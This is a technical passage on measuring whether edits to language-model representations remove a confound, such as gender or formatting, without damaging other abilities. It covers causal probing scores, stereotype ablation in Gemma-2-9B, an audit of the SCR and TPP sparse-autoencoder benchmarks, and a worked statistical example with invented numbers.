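RAVEL judges an edit by the model's answers. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, judge it by what probes can read from the edited activations. They call these validation probes, and train them on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. Their scores use the total variation distance between two probability distributions,

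δ(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have nothing in common.

**Completeness** measures how fully the edit transforms its target. If the edit is supposed to remove a property with k possible values, a validation probe should afterwards give each value the same probability. With u for that even distribution and p for the probe's actual output,

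c = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) δ(p, u).

The factor k/(k − 1) makes the score 0 when the probe still assigns probability 1 to one value. Canby and colleagues also test counterfactual edits, which replace one value with another, such as singular with plural. For these, c = 1 − δ(p, p*), where p* assigns probability 1 to the new value.

**Selectivity** measures how little the edit changes a probe's output for some other property. If q is the output before the edit and q′ the output after it,

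s = 1 − δ(q′, q)/m,

where m is the largest distance possible from q. **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, R = 2cs/(c + s), after averaging each over the test examples.

Suppose that after an edit, a gender probe gives "female" a probability of 0.7. The distance from an even split is 0.2, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the probability of "nurse" falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the distance is 0.1 and the largest possible distance, m, is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.9 = 0.89. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is 0.72.

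Canby and colleagues applied the scores to BERT's choice of verb in sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the property to keep was whether the nearer noun ("keys") is singular or plural. They trained the validation probes on data in which the two properties were independent, because a probe trained on correlated properties might detect both. They left the properties correlated in the data for the editing methods, as a real user might have to. The table gives the results at BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

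| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

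AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes an activation across each probe's boundary instead of erasing the direction. The three nonlinear methods change activations, either gradually or in one step, so that a nonlinear probe predicts the new value. RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal most lowers a linear probe's accuracy. No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 of 12 and AlterRep did best in the last three, while the removal methods did worst at nearly all layers.

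Canby and colleagues offer an explanation that partly excuses the poor results of removal methods. A counterfactual edit imitates a possible sentence, such as one with "boys" instead of "boy". No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so activations without that information are unlike anything the validation probe was trained on. The probe may then give an unjustifiably confident answer, which lowers completeness. It is therefore best to compare removal methods with one another. When the goal is to remove a concept from a model rather than study how the model uses it, Canby and colleagues recommend comparing the probe's output with the actual frequency of each value instead of an even split.

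The reliability score can also be high for destructive edits. If an edit left the validation probes at fifty-fifty for both properties, completeness would be 1 and selectivity would be at least 0.5 for any property with two values. Reliability would then be at least 0.67, higher than every method in the table except AlterRep. A selectivity below 0.5, as for the nonlinear methods, means that the edit often reversed the other property instead of just making it uncertain. An evaluator who adopts these scores should include an edit that destroys all information and one that does nothing, as reference points.

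### Removing stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B while keeping names

Zhengyang Shan and Aaron Mueller directly tested a legitimate use of the removed concept in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked it to put a demographic label after each. Recognising race or gender from first names is a wanted ability, but a demographic label on a profession can only reflect a stereotype. They tested whether an edit could remove the stereotyping and leave the recognition of names intact.

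Shan and Mueller used 400 names, 50 for each combination of four races and two genders, and 41 professions. They measured accuracy on the names. For the professions, they measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels and an even split. Their normalised figures imply logarithms to base 2, so a profession the model always gives to the same gender scores 1, and one it always gives to the same race scores 2. They also asked for the education level of each profession, where some answers are better than others, and compared the labels with US employment statistics.

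They ranked latents in two ways and ablated the top 100 in each layer. Attribution ranks latents by their estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer, much like the first step of SHIFT. Correlation ranks them by how closely their activation follows a demographic label. They also tried ablating the latents that appeared in both rankings, and those in the attribution ranking only. Each cell of the table gives name accuracy in percent, followed by the stereotyping score for professions, where lower is better.

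| Latents ablated | Race, chosen on names | Race, chosen on professions | Gender, chosen on names | Gender, chosen on professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 / 0.910 | 94.9 / 0.910 | 87.3 / 0.686 | 87.3 / 0.686 |
| Attribution | 92.9 / 0.599 | 94.3 / 0.700 | 88.0 / 0.644 | 87.3 / 0.662 |
| Correlation | 95.2 / 1.125 | 81.1 / 1.011 | 87.5 / 0.656 | 87.6 / 0.690 |
| In both rankings | 95.1 / 1.784 | 94.6 / 0.911 | 87.5 / 0.688 | 87.5 / 0.693 |
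| Attribution only | 93.1 / 0.615 | 94.5 / 0.653 | 88.1 / 0.638 | 87.3 / 0.663 |

Attribution worked as Shan and Mueller had hoped. Ablating the race latents chosen on names reduced racial stereotyping by 34 percent and lowered name accuracy by 2 points. The corresponding gender ablation reduced stereotyping by 6 percent without lowering accuracy.

Selecting latents by correlation made racial stereotyping worse, by 24 percent with latents chosen on names and 11 percent with latents chosen on professions. Ablating the latents chosen on professions also lowered name accuracy by nearly 14 points, the largest drop in recognition in the table. The appendix figures show that bias increased, although the paper's main text describes a minimal improvement. Ablating the latents in both rankings pushed the race score to 1.784 out of a possible 2, so the model must have assigned most professions to a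 single race almost every time.

For education, the order was reversed. Ablating the latents that attribution chose on the education task raised the divergence from the employment statistics by 75.5 percent, from 1.692 to 2.969, while ablating the correlation latents lowered it by 30.7 percent. Shan and Mueller call the failure with the attribution latents "prior collapse", because the model fell back on "Bachelor" for almost everything. It had given teachers a bachelor's degree 75 percent of the time and a master's 25 percent, but after the edit it always gave them a bachelor's.

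The education task also reveals damage from two edits that would have seemed harmless in an evaluation limited to names and stereotypes. Ablating the attribution latents chosen on gender and professions reduced gender stereotyping by only 3.5 percent and left name accuracy unchanged, but raised the education divergence by 34 percent, to 2.266. The equivalent race ablation raised it by 19 percent.

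The effects varied widely between professions, which the averages don't show. Ablating the race latents selected by attribution on names lowered the score by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. The gender ablation hardly changed the scores for most professions, and three professions account for nearly all of the average improvement. The scores for cook, CEO and supervisor fell by 0.59, 0.54 and 0.54, a total of 1.67, while the average over all 41 professions fell by 0.042, a total of about 1.72.

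Shan and Mueller checked fluency by measuring the perplexity of the edited model's output with another language model, GPT-2 Large. Perplexity rose by 30 percent on average for attribution and by 4 percent for correlation. The increase was only 3.4 percent for the race latents chosen on names but 70.5 percent for the gender latents chosen on professions. The output often remained usable despite stray punctuation or spacing. But some labels were invalid, and Shan and Mueller left these out of the stereotyping scores. On the race-and-profession task, only 73.6 percent of labels were valid on average after ablation, and the scores cover only those labels.

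The latents may explain why other abilities suffered. The interpretable examples with the highest attribution responded to dates and numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller think the model uses formal language as a stand-in for competence, which it then associates with particular groups. A person inspecting latents for SHIFT would probably not have marked any of these as related to race or gender. Latents this general are also likely to be useful for other tasks.

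The favourable result for race depended on the prompt. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every race ablation reduced name accuracy and increased stereotyping. The gender ablations still reduced stereotyping, but now they also reduced accuracy somewhat. The smaller Gemma-2-2B recognised race from names only 61.8 percent of the time before any edit, which is too low for a good test of whether an edit preserves that ability.

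They also tested the gender ablations on Winogender, a set of 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun contradicts the stereotype of the occupation. Ablating the latents chosen by attribution raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 percent and overall accuracy from 78.5 to 81.4 percent, so the edit didn't harm this use of gender. But the other three selections raised accuracy on the 240 sentences almost as much, to between 78.3 and 78.9 percent. One of them, the latents in both rankings, hadn't reduced stereotyping in the list task at all. Attribution got about two more of the 240 sentences right than correlation did. Without a matched random control, it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right latents.

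## Whether the published benchmark scores can rank methods

An audit by Chanin in May 2026 found that Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) do not reliably rank sparse autoencoders, although both scores look well suited to choosing one for removing a confound. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the two scores, which are based on SHIFT, in 2024. Both are included in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests published in 2025 with more than 200 autoencoders for two small language models.

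### How SCR works

SCR automates the biography experiment. In *SAEBench*, it uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the confound, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with review sentiment as the confound.

1. Train a linear probe on a perfectly biased set, such as male professors and female nurses.
2. Train another probe to predict the confound, and rank every latent by its attribution to that probe.
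3. Set the N highest-ranked latents to zero. Everything else in the activations stays, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.
4. Run the biased probe on the balanced set without retraining it, and calculate the recovered fraction from its average accuracy.

The attribution of a latent is

I = (d·w)(ā₁ − ā₀),

where d is the latent's output direction, w is the weights of the confound probe, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the latent's average activations on women's and men's biographies. Suppose d·w is 0.5 and the averages are 0.4 and 0.1. Then I is 0.15, which is exactly what this latent contributes to the gap between the probe's average scores for women and men. A latent that responds to "the" may have a larger d·w, but its two averages are nearly equal, so its attribution is close to zero. SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of I.

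In SCR, nobody inspects the latents, so it is closer to the feature skyline than to SHIFT. It tests whether an autoencoder isolates a concept that already has labels, but not whether a person could have found the right latents. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version in which a language model judged each latent in place of a human, but they dropped the judge from *SAEBench* because of its cost and possible biases.

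Scoring without retraining can greatly change a method's result. For SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, the recovered fraction in average profession accuracy is 0.30 without retraining and 1.00 with it, and SCR would include only the lower figure.

### How TPP works

TPP needs no correlated labels, so it works on any text dataset with several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The evaluator trains one probe per class to distinguish that class from a mix of the others. The evaluator then ablates the N latents with the highest attribution to one probe and measures how much accuracy each probe loses. The score is the average accuracy loss of the targeted probes minus the average accuracy loss of the rest. The invented figures below are accuracy losses in percentage points.

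| Class whose latents are ablated | Nurse probe | Professor probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Professor | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Dentist | 6 | 0 | 16 |

The targeted probes lose 16 points on average and the others lose 3, so TPP is 13 points, or 0.13.

The formula in the 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues uses maxima where later descriptions use means. With the largest losses, the score here would be 20 − 9 = 11 points, and a single unusual class could change it. If the 2024 results really used maxima, they aren't comparable with later ones. *SAEBench* uses means but, like the 2024 paper, writes the subtraction in an order that gives a successful ablation a negative score. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest version, using means and counting losses as positive.

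### The original sanity checks

Karvonen and colleagues reasoned that a good score should rise while an autoencoder trains and peak at a moderate sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, with N = 50 and the language-model judge, SCR met both criteria. On average, the autoencoders reached 85 percent of their final SCR score in the first 10 percent of training. For two newer designs, the score peaked when between 20 and 100 latents were active per token. TPP also rose during training, but its best scores came at a different sparsity. The newer designs scored higher than the standard one on both metrics.

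The judge was only moderately reliable. Its agreement with human labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so the judge seemed unnecessary.

Without the judge, however, a randomly initialised autoencoder did relatively well on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to its density, with about 9,000 latents active at once in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With so many random directions, some probably match a concept by chance, as with the frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues. The high correlations did not reveal this effect because the trained autoencoders were far sparser.

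*SAEBench* reports a different random baseline, using autoencoders trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. These got higher TPP scores than autoencoders trained on the real Pythia-1B, but much lower SCR scores. The paper warns against reading the higher TPP scores as a failure of the metric, since probes on a random model start from a lower accuracy and TPP measures changes within one model. The warning is reasonable, but it also means that TPP scores should not be compared between language models.

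### Running the same test five times

Chanin tested SCR, TPP and four other scores in three ways: repeating each measurement on a fixed autoencoder, tracking the scores through training, and using artificial data for which the right answer is known.

For the first test, he ran each benchmark five times on a 65,000-latent autoencoder that Google released for Gemma-2-2B. He changed only the random seed, so any spread in the results is noise. The last row of the table shows sae-probes, which uses 113 classification tasks to measure how well a probe can detect a concept from a few latents, here five.

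| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| sae-probes | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The last column gives the 95 percent threshold for the difference between two autoencoders with one run each. If a single run has standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the threshold is 2.78 times s√2, or 3.93s, instead of the usual 1.96 times s√2. For TPP at N = 10, the threshold is larger than the score itself.

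Averaging several runs makes smaller differences reliable, though it helps less than Chanin suggests. He puts the threshold at roughly 1.6s with three runs per autoencoder and 1.0s with five, but his formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s. For SCR at N = 10, that makes the smallest reliable difference 0.018 with three runs and 0.012 with five. The noise also depends on the autoencoder. On one for GPT-2 small, SCR at N = 500 averaged 0.222 with a standard deviation of 0.060, so two single runs would have to differ by 0.24 for the difference to be reliable.

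Some published differences are larger than the noise. *SAEBench* reports that Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries so that the first few thousand latents work on their own, lead on SCR by 30 to 40 percent. On a score of 0.26, a 30 percent lead is about 0.08, well above the noise at the paper's setting of N = 20.

Rerunning a benchmark with new seeds on the same trained autoencoder does not measure the variation that comes from training. Chanin therefore trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders three times each and scored nine snapshots of every run. For SCR at N = 10, the variant accounted for 9 percent of the variance, the training seed for 45 percent and the snapshot for 46 percent. For TPP at N = 10, the shares were 10, 13 and 77 percent. Noise alone would give the variants a share above 5 percent about one time in five.

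On both scores, each of the three seeds also produced a different winner. This is weak evidence, because three random picks from four variants would all differ 38 percent of the time, as Chanin acknowledges. The variance shares are better evidence that neither score can rank similar designs.

### Scores that fall during training

In the second test, Chanin trained four quite different autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. At N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, TPP by between 0.026 and 0.062 per billion tokens. At N = 10, TPP rose slightly for all four, but SCR still fell for the two that weren't Matryoshka autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

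This result appears to contradict the 2024 check, possibly because the two studies covered different stretches of training. Karvonen and colleagues trained for 200 million tokens and saw most of the improvement in the first 20 million. Chanin fitted his trends only to scores from after the first 100 million tokens. The scores may well rise quickly and then decline slowly.

Chanin's analysis of training shows that a moderately trained autoencoder can outscore a fully trained one. It leaves out the untrained snapshot, so the decline in score doesn't justify his conclusion that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

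The score might also fall because more training splits one broad gender latent into several narrow ones, so that ablating a fixed number removes less. *SAEBench* suggests splitting as the reason SCR gets worse in wider dictionaries. Splitting explains a fall at N = 10 better than one at N = 500, where the number of ablated latents should be enough to include all the narrow ones. A falling score alone can't distinguish a faulty benchmark from an autoencoder that has become harder to edit.

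### Artificial data with a known answer

The third test makes that distinction possible. Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, some of which depend on others and some of which are much rarer. He trained 35 autoencoders with 4,096 latents each, across five designs and seven levels of sparsity. Each latent can be paired with a true direction, and the average cosine similarity of the pairs measures how well the autoencoder recovered the true directions. He also built a perfect autoencoder by hand from the 4,096 most frequent true directions and their exact activations.

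The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this measure of quality. A value of 1 means the score puts the 35 autoencoders in the right order, and −1 means it puts them in reverse.

| Score | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, on features common enough for the autoencoder to learn | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, on features too rare for it to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

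At N = 10, SCR orders the trained autoencoders fairly well but places the perfect autoencoder below 11 of them. At N = 500, it mostly ranks worse autoencoders above better ones. TPP is unrelated to quality at N = 10 and improves with larger N, but it tracks quality more closely on features that the autoencoders lacked the capacity to represent. Sparse probing, which includes sae-probes, stayed between +0.48 and +0.87 on most of the features it was supposed to detect.

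The fixed N probably explains much of SCR's trouble. A perfect autoencoder has one latent for the confound, or two in the tasks where Chanin defined the confound as either of two features. Ablating ten latents therefore removes at least eight other real features, some perhaps useful for the task. An autoencoder that spread the confound over ten latents would lose no other features. At N = 500, the test ablates 12 percent of the dictionary. If this explanation is right, letting each autoencoder use its own best N, chosen on a tuning split, would remove most of the perfect autoencoder's disadvantage.

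Chanin also repeated the test on three variations of the artificial data, where SCR's correlation with quality at N = 10 was +0.90, +0.30 and −0.10. He considers these differences too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But they are far weaker evidence than the results from the 35 autoencoders, because each variation had only five trained autoencoders, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5.

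### What the audit means for a removal method

Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP to evaluate autoencoders. He recommends reporting reconstruction error, sparse probing (preferably sae-probes), automated interpretability scores, and the combined RAVEL score. He also suggests improving the suite by making probe training more dependable and adding a wider variety of datasets, since SCR and TPP use only two each.

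He also lists several limits. The artificial data come from one family of models, and real features may behave differently. The training test and the comparison of variants used only Gemma-2-2B, and the four long training runs had one seed each. He examined the scores only as *SAEBench* configures them, so his results don't show how the original methods would do with other settings. A score that passes every check on artificial data could still be inaccurate for a real language model.

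The audit concerns the ranking of autoencoders. Whether a particular edit removed a particular confound doesn't depend on SCR being a good benchmark. For example, Marks and colleagues measured SHIFT's gain in profession accuracy directly, on balanced biographies. SCR puts the same kind of measurement on a common scale, and the accuracy gain behind each score is real. But a higher score is weak evidence that an autoencoder is better, or that it will do better on a different confound.

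An evaluator with a balanced test set and three candidate autoencoders should therefore try all three on the actual task, even if one has a published SCR lead of 0.02. A low score doesn't rule out an autoencoder either, given how much retraining the probe can recover.

Replacing SCR with one of the recommended scores also carries a risk. Chanin damaged a working autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B by shuffling its output directions, so that each latent still activated on the right texts but ablating it removed the wrong vector. He also built an autoencoder with random weights, tuned to the same sparsity as the working one.

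| Score | Working | Outputs shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The top three scores depend only on when latents activate, so they can't show that the shuffled autoencoder is useless for editing, which SCR and RAVEL show easily. SCR at small N is still a reasonable way to screen out broken autoencoders when choosing one for editing, though it can't rank the rest. RAVEL's combined score also varies little across random seeds, but Chanin couldn't check it on artificial data because it needs a real language model to answer questions.

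Researchers have continued to use both scores. Gupte and colleagues, who do not cite the audit, used them to test whether autoencoders still work on language models trained repeatedly on their own output. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR got worse in later rounds, while the change in TPP switched sign between rounds and layers. Noise as large as Chanin measured could produce that pattern without any real change, and Gupte and colleagues trained each sequence of models only once. They sensibly use sparse probing as their main evidence about individual latents and treat SCR and TPP as complementary.

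### Checks for any score

An evaluator can check any score, including a new one, in the same way before using it to compare removal methods.

For a benchmark's scores to rank methods, a perfect solution must score highest. Checking this requires a task whose perfect solution is known. You can create such a task by adding a fixed vector to the activations of every text in one class of the biased set, and of half the texts in each class of the balanced set. Subtracting the vector from those same activations is then a perfect edit. If another edit beats it by more than the noise, the score measures something besides removal.

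**A random solution must score worse than the real methods.** The random autoencoder that did well on TPP in 2024 was very dense, while the one in the table above had a normal sparsity and scored close to zero. An evaluation should therefore include more than one kind of random baseline.

**Repeated runs must agree.** Five runs with different seeds give a rough estimate of s, the standard deviation of the scores. The smallest difference worth discussing between two single runs is then 3.93s. If a method trains its own component, such as an autoencoder or a probe, each run should repeat that training.

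**A ranking must hold when N changes.** *SAEBench* reports that the order of the designs was stable from N = 5 to N = 50 but not at 500, which it describes as more latents than anyone could inspect. Two of Google's autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B show how easily the order can change. These are the average SCR scores from Chanin's five runs on each.

| Latents in the autoencoder | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
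|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| 65,536 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |

The narrower autoencoder scores clearly higher up to N = 50. The wider one scores higher at N = 500, but with five runs each, the difference is barely distinguishable from noise. The ranking also depends on whether the autoencoders are compared at the same number of latents or the same share of their dictionaries. Five latents are the same share of the narrow dictionary as twenty are of the wide one, and at those settings the wide autoencoder leads by 0.263 to 0.215.

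## A complete evaluation worked through with numbers

A team trains a classifier to judge whether answers to exam questions are correct. In the training data, every correct answer has a green badge and every incorrect answer has a grey one, so the badge is a perfect confound. The team then tries two methods meant to stop the classifier from using the badge. The numbers for this classifier are invented.

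For the balanced test set, the team takes 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers and shows each one twice, once with each badge. This gives four groups of 500. Another 2,000 answers, half of them correct, have no badge. Methods A and B use the same labelled data to choose latents of the same autoencoder, set those latents to zero, and leave the classifier's weights unchanged. The input-removal oracle is a new classifier trained and tested on answers with the badges deleted. The table gives accuracies in percent.

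| Classifier | Correct, green | Incorrect, grey | Correct, grey | Incorrect, green | No badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 96 | 46 | 44 | 84 |
| Retrained with badges deleted | 85 | 87 | 85 | 87 | not run |
| Method A, 20 units | 86 | 88 | 78 | 76 | 83 |
| Method B, 200 units | 82 | 84 | 81 | 81 | 79 |
| Method B, 20 units | 93 | 93 | 58 | 56 | 83.5 |

The oracle scores the same with either badge because the two copies of an answer are identical once the badge is gone.

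### A tie on the headline score

The original classifier is right 96 percent of the time when the badge matches the truth and 45 percent when it doesn't, so there is plenty of reliance to remove. Its balanced mean is (96 + 96 + 46 + 44)/4 = 70.5, and the oracle's is 86. Methods A and B (with 200 units) both reach 82, which gives them the same recovered fraction:

(82 − 70.5)/(86 − 70.5) = 11.5/15.5 = 0.74.

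The team also ran random edits of both sizes. Those of 20 units changed almost nothing, so the table includes only those of 200.

| Classifier | Balanced mean | Recovered fraction | Worst group | Matching minus conflicting half | Loss without a badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 0 | 44 | 51 | 0 |
| Retrained with badges deleted | 86 | 1 | 85 | 0 | not run |
| Method A, 20 units | 82 | 0.74 | 76 | 10 | 1 |
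| Method B, 200 units | 82 | 0.74 | 81 | 2 | 5 |
| Method B, 20 units | 75 | 0.29 | 56 | 36 | 0.5 |
| Random, 200 units (average) | 71.5 | 0.06 | not recorded | not recorded | 4 |

A and B both fall four points short of the oracle, but for different reasons. A is one point above the oracle in the matching half and nine below it in the conflicting half, so it still relies on the badge. Changing the badge must flip at least 10 percent of its answers. B is three points below the oracle in one half and five below in the other. A similar loss in both halves suggests damage, as does the five-point loss on badge-free answers.

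B may no longer use the badge at all, because the three-point gap between its best and worst groups could be sampling noise. *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, a 2022 paper on differences in performance between groups, finds that such noise inflates the usual summaries of these differences. With 500 answers per group, four groups with the same true accuracy would typically differ by 2 to 3.5 points from best to worst, depending on how often the classifier treats the two copies of an answer alike.

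B's score of 79 percent without badges is harder to explain, because it is lower than its score in either half with them. The badge-free answers are a different set, which may be more difficult. Alternatively, the edit may disturb inputs without a badge more than inputs with one.

### Equal counts and random edits

When both methods edit 20 units, A is clearly better. It scores 7 points higher on the balanced mean and 20 points higher in the worst group, and loses only half a point more on badge-free answers. A is also the better choice if the team allows a measured loss of at most one point on badge-free answers, since that limit rules out B at 200 units.

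A's loss of one point is hard to distinguish from zero. If the team ignores that both classifiers judged the same 2,000 answers, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 3.3. The result doesn't show that A did any damage, but it doesn't rule out a loss of three points. B's loss of 5 points also has a standard error of 1.2, so it is clearly real.

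B's choice of units matters, because ablating 200 random units gains 1 point on the balanced mean, while B gains 11.5. But the random edits also lose 4 points without a badge, so most of B's 5-point loss there probably comes from ablating that many units, whichever ones they are.

Published edits don't always pass such a test. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) edited single latents to stop language models from revealing memorised personal details, such as names and phone numbers. In 17 of 36 cases, the edit made the details clearly less probable. Only one case passed a stricter test, which also required the details to fall in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and both effects to be at least five times as large as those of equally large changes in random directions. That edit changed accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks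 by at most one point, while two of the failed edits lowered it by between 12 and 34 points.

The kind of random edit also matters. In one of their cases, the chosen latent had a much stronger effect than random directions in activation space, but a weaker effect than 14 of 20 directions taken from other latents in the same autoencoder. The team should therefore draw B's random units from the autoencoder that B uses.

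### B's lead in the worst group

B's best result is its worst-group accuracy of 81 percent, compared with 76 for A. Both figures can come from the same group, incorrect answers with a green badge. If the two methods had judged separate samples of 500, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.76 × 0.24/500 + 0.81 × 0.19/500) = 0.026,

or 2.6 points. The lead is 5/2.6 = 1.93 standard errors, just under the conventional threshold of 1.96, and the 95 percent interval runs from −0.1 to 10.1 points.

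Both methods judged the same 500 answers, so the team should use a paired comparison, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends. B got 25 more answers right than A. If B alone was right on 63 answers and A alone on 38, the standard error falls to 2.0 points and the lead becomes 2.5 standard errors. The lead passes the threshold if the methods disagree on fewer than about 164 of the 500 answers. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 169, so even a slight tendency to fail on the same answers would put the lead past the threshold. The table of accuracies doesn't show how often the methods disagree, which is a good reason to save every individual answer.

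Passing the threshold still wouldn't be conclusive, because the team picked this group for being A's worst. Among correct answers with a grey badge, B leads by only 3 points, with an unpaired standard error of 2.6.

### Deleting the badge

Deletion beats both edits. Its balanced mean is 86 percent, against 82 for each edit, and its worst-group score is 85, against 81 and 76. Because each answer appears twice, the balanced set has only 1,000 distinct answers, and treating its 2,000 results as independent would make the means look too precise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related test items like these, and he found they were up to three times as large as naive ones on existing benchmarks. The four-point lead has a standard error of only 1.6 points, even if the team counts each pair as one observation and ignores the precision gained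 by comparing classifiers on the same answers.

Neither edit included retraining, so a fairer reference for them is the original classifier's score of 84 percent on answers without badges. If the two sets of answers are equally hard, the recovered fraction for A and B rises to 11.5/13.5 = 0.85. But the original classifier would still beat both edits if the badges were stripped from its input, and this requires no training or autoencoder.

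Given these numbers, the team should delete the badges and retrain. If retraining is impossible, the team should strip the badges at test time. An edit is worth considering only if the badges are hard to remove, perhaps because they are part of a scanned image. In that case, edit A is better if many answers will have no badge, and edit B is better if misleading badges are common and the worst group matters most. If answers never have badges in deployment, both edits make the original classifier worse.

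### The same trade-offs in reward models

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in reward models, with formatting as the confound. The benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one. The correct response has the richer style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the incorrect response has the richer style in the Hard split. These are the results for one of the paper's six main models, in percent.

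| Edit | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| SteerRM, which ablates 10 latents | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 |

The subtraction method reversed the bias and removed most of the model's ability to judge content, even though it has the best score on the Hard split. SteerRM does little harm on the Normal split but leaves about two thirds of the original gap between Easy and Hard. Sun and colleagues point out that its five-point drop on the Easy split is at least partly due to losing a shortcut.

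Overcorrection also happens in training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that several recent reward models penalise long answers after being trained on data curated to remove the preference for them. Reporting the size of the gap without its sign would hide this.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reduced the same kind of bias by reweighting the training data, and had to choose between two versions much like A and B. The first gained 14.2 points on the Hard split, lost 1.4 on RewardBench 2 (a separate test of reward models), and left average accuracy over the three splits about the same. The second gained 10.2 points on the Hard split and lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2, but raised average accuracy by 1.7. They trained every version with five random seeds and took differences seed by seed. The two losses on RewardBench 2 had standard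 errors of 0.4 and 0.5 points, so both are real. They also list SteerRM's results beside their own, but SteerRM used a different base model, so the gains don't show which method is better.

### Runs that would settle the rest

The badge experiment leaves several questions open, and most of them need only cheap runs.

1. **More edit sizes.** The team should run both methods at 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 units. B at 100 units might keep most of its gain at half the damage, and A at 50 might remove the rest of the reliance. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of latents from 5 to 50, average accuracy peaked at 30, although their main results use 10. The team could also match the edits by how far they move the activations. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, did this when comparing autoencoder edits with simply removing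 the directions of greatest variance, so as to separate the choice of directions from the amount erased.
2. **The same answers without badges.** Running every classifier on the 1,000 balanced answers with their badges stripped would show whether B's 79 percent reflects damage or harder answers. It would also replace the assumption behind the figure of 0.85.
3. **Retraining after the edit.** Refitting the classifier's last layer on the biased set would show how much of B's loss is recoverable and whether the reliance on the badge returns.
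4. **More test answers.** Miller gives a formula for the number of examples needed. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5 percent level, it is n = 7.85v/δ², where v is the variance of the difference in score on a single answer. Confirming a 5-point lead takes about 620 new answers per group if A and B disagree on 20 percent of them, and about 1,060 if their errors are unrelated. Confirming A's one-point loss takes about 3,100 badge-free answers even if the edit changes whether the classifier is right on only 4 percent of them.
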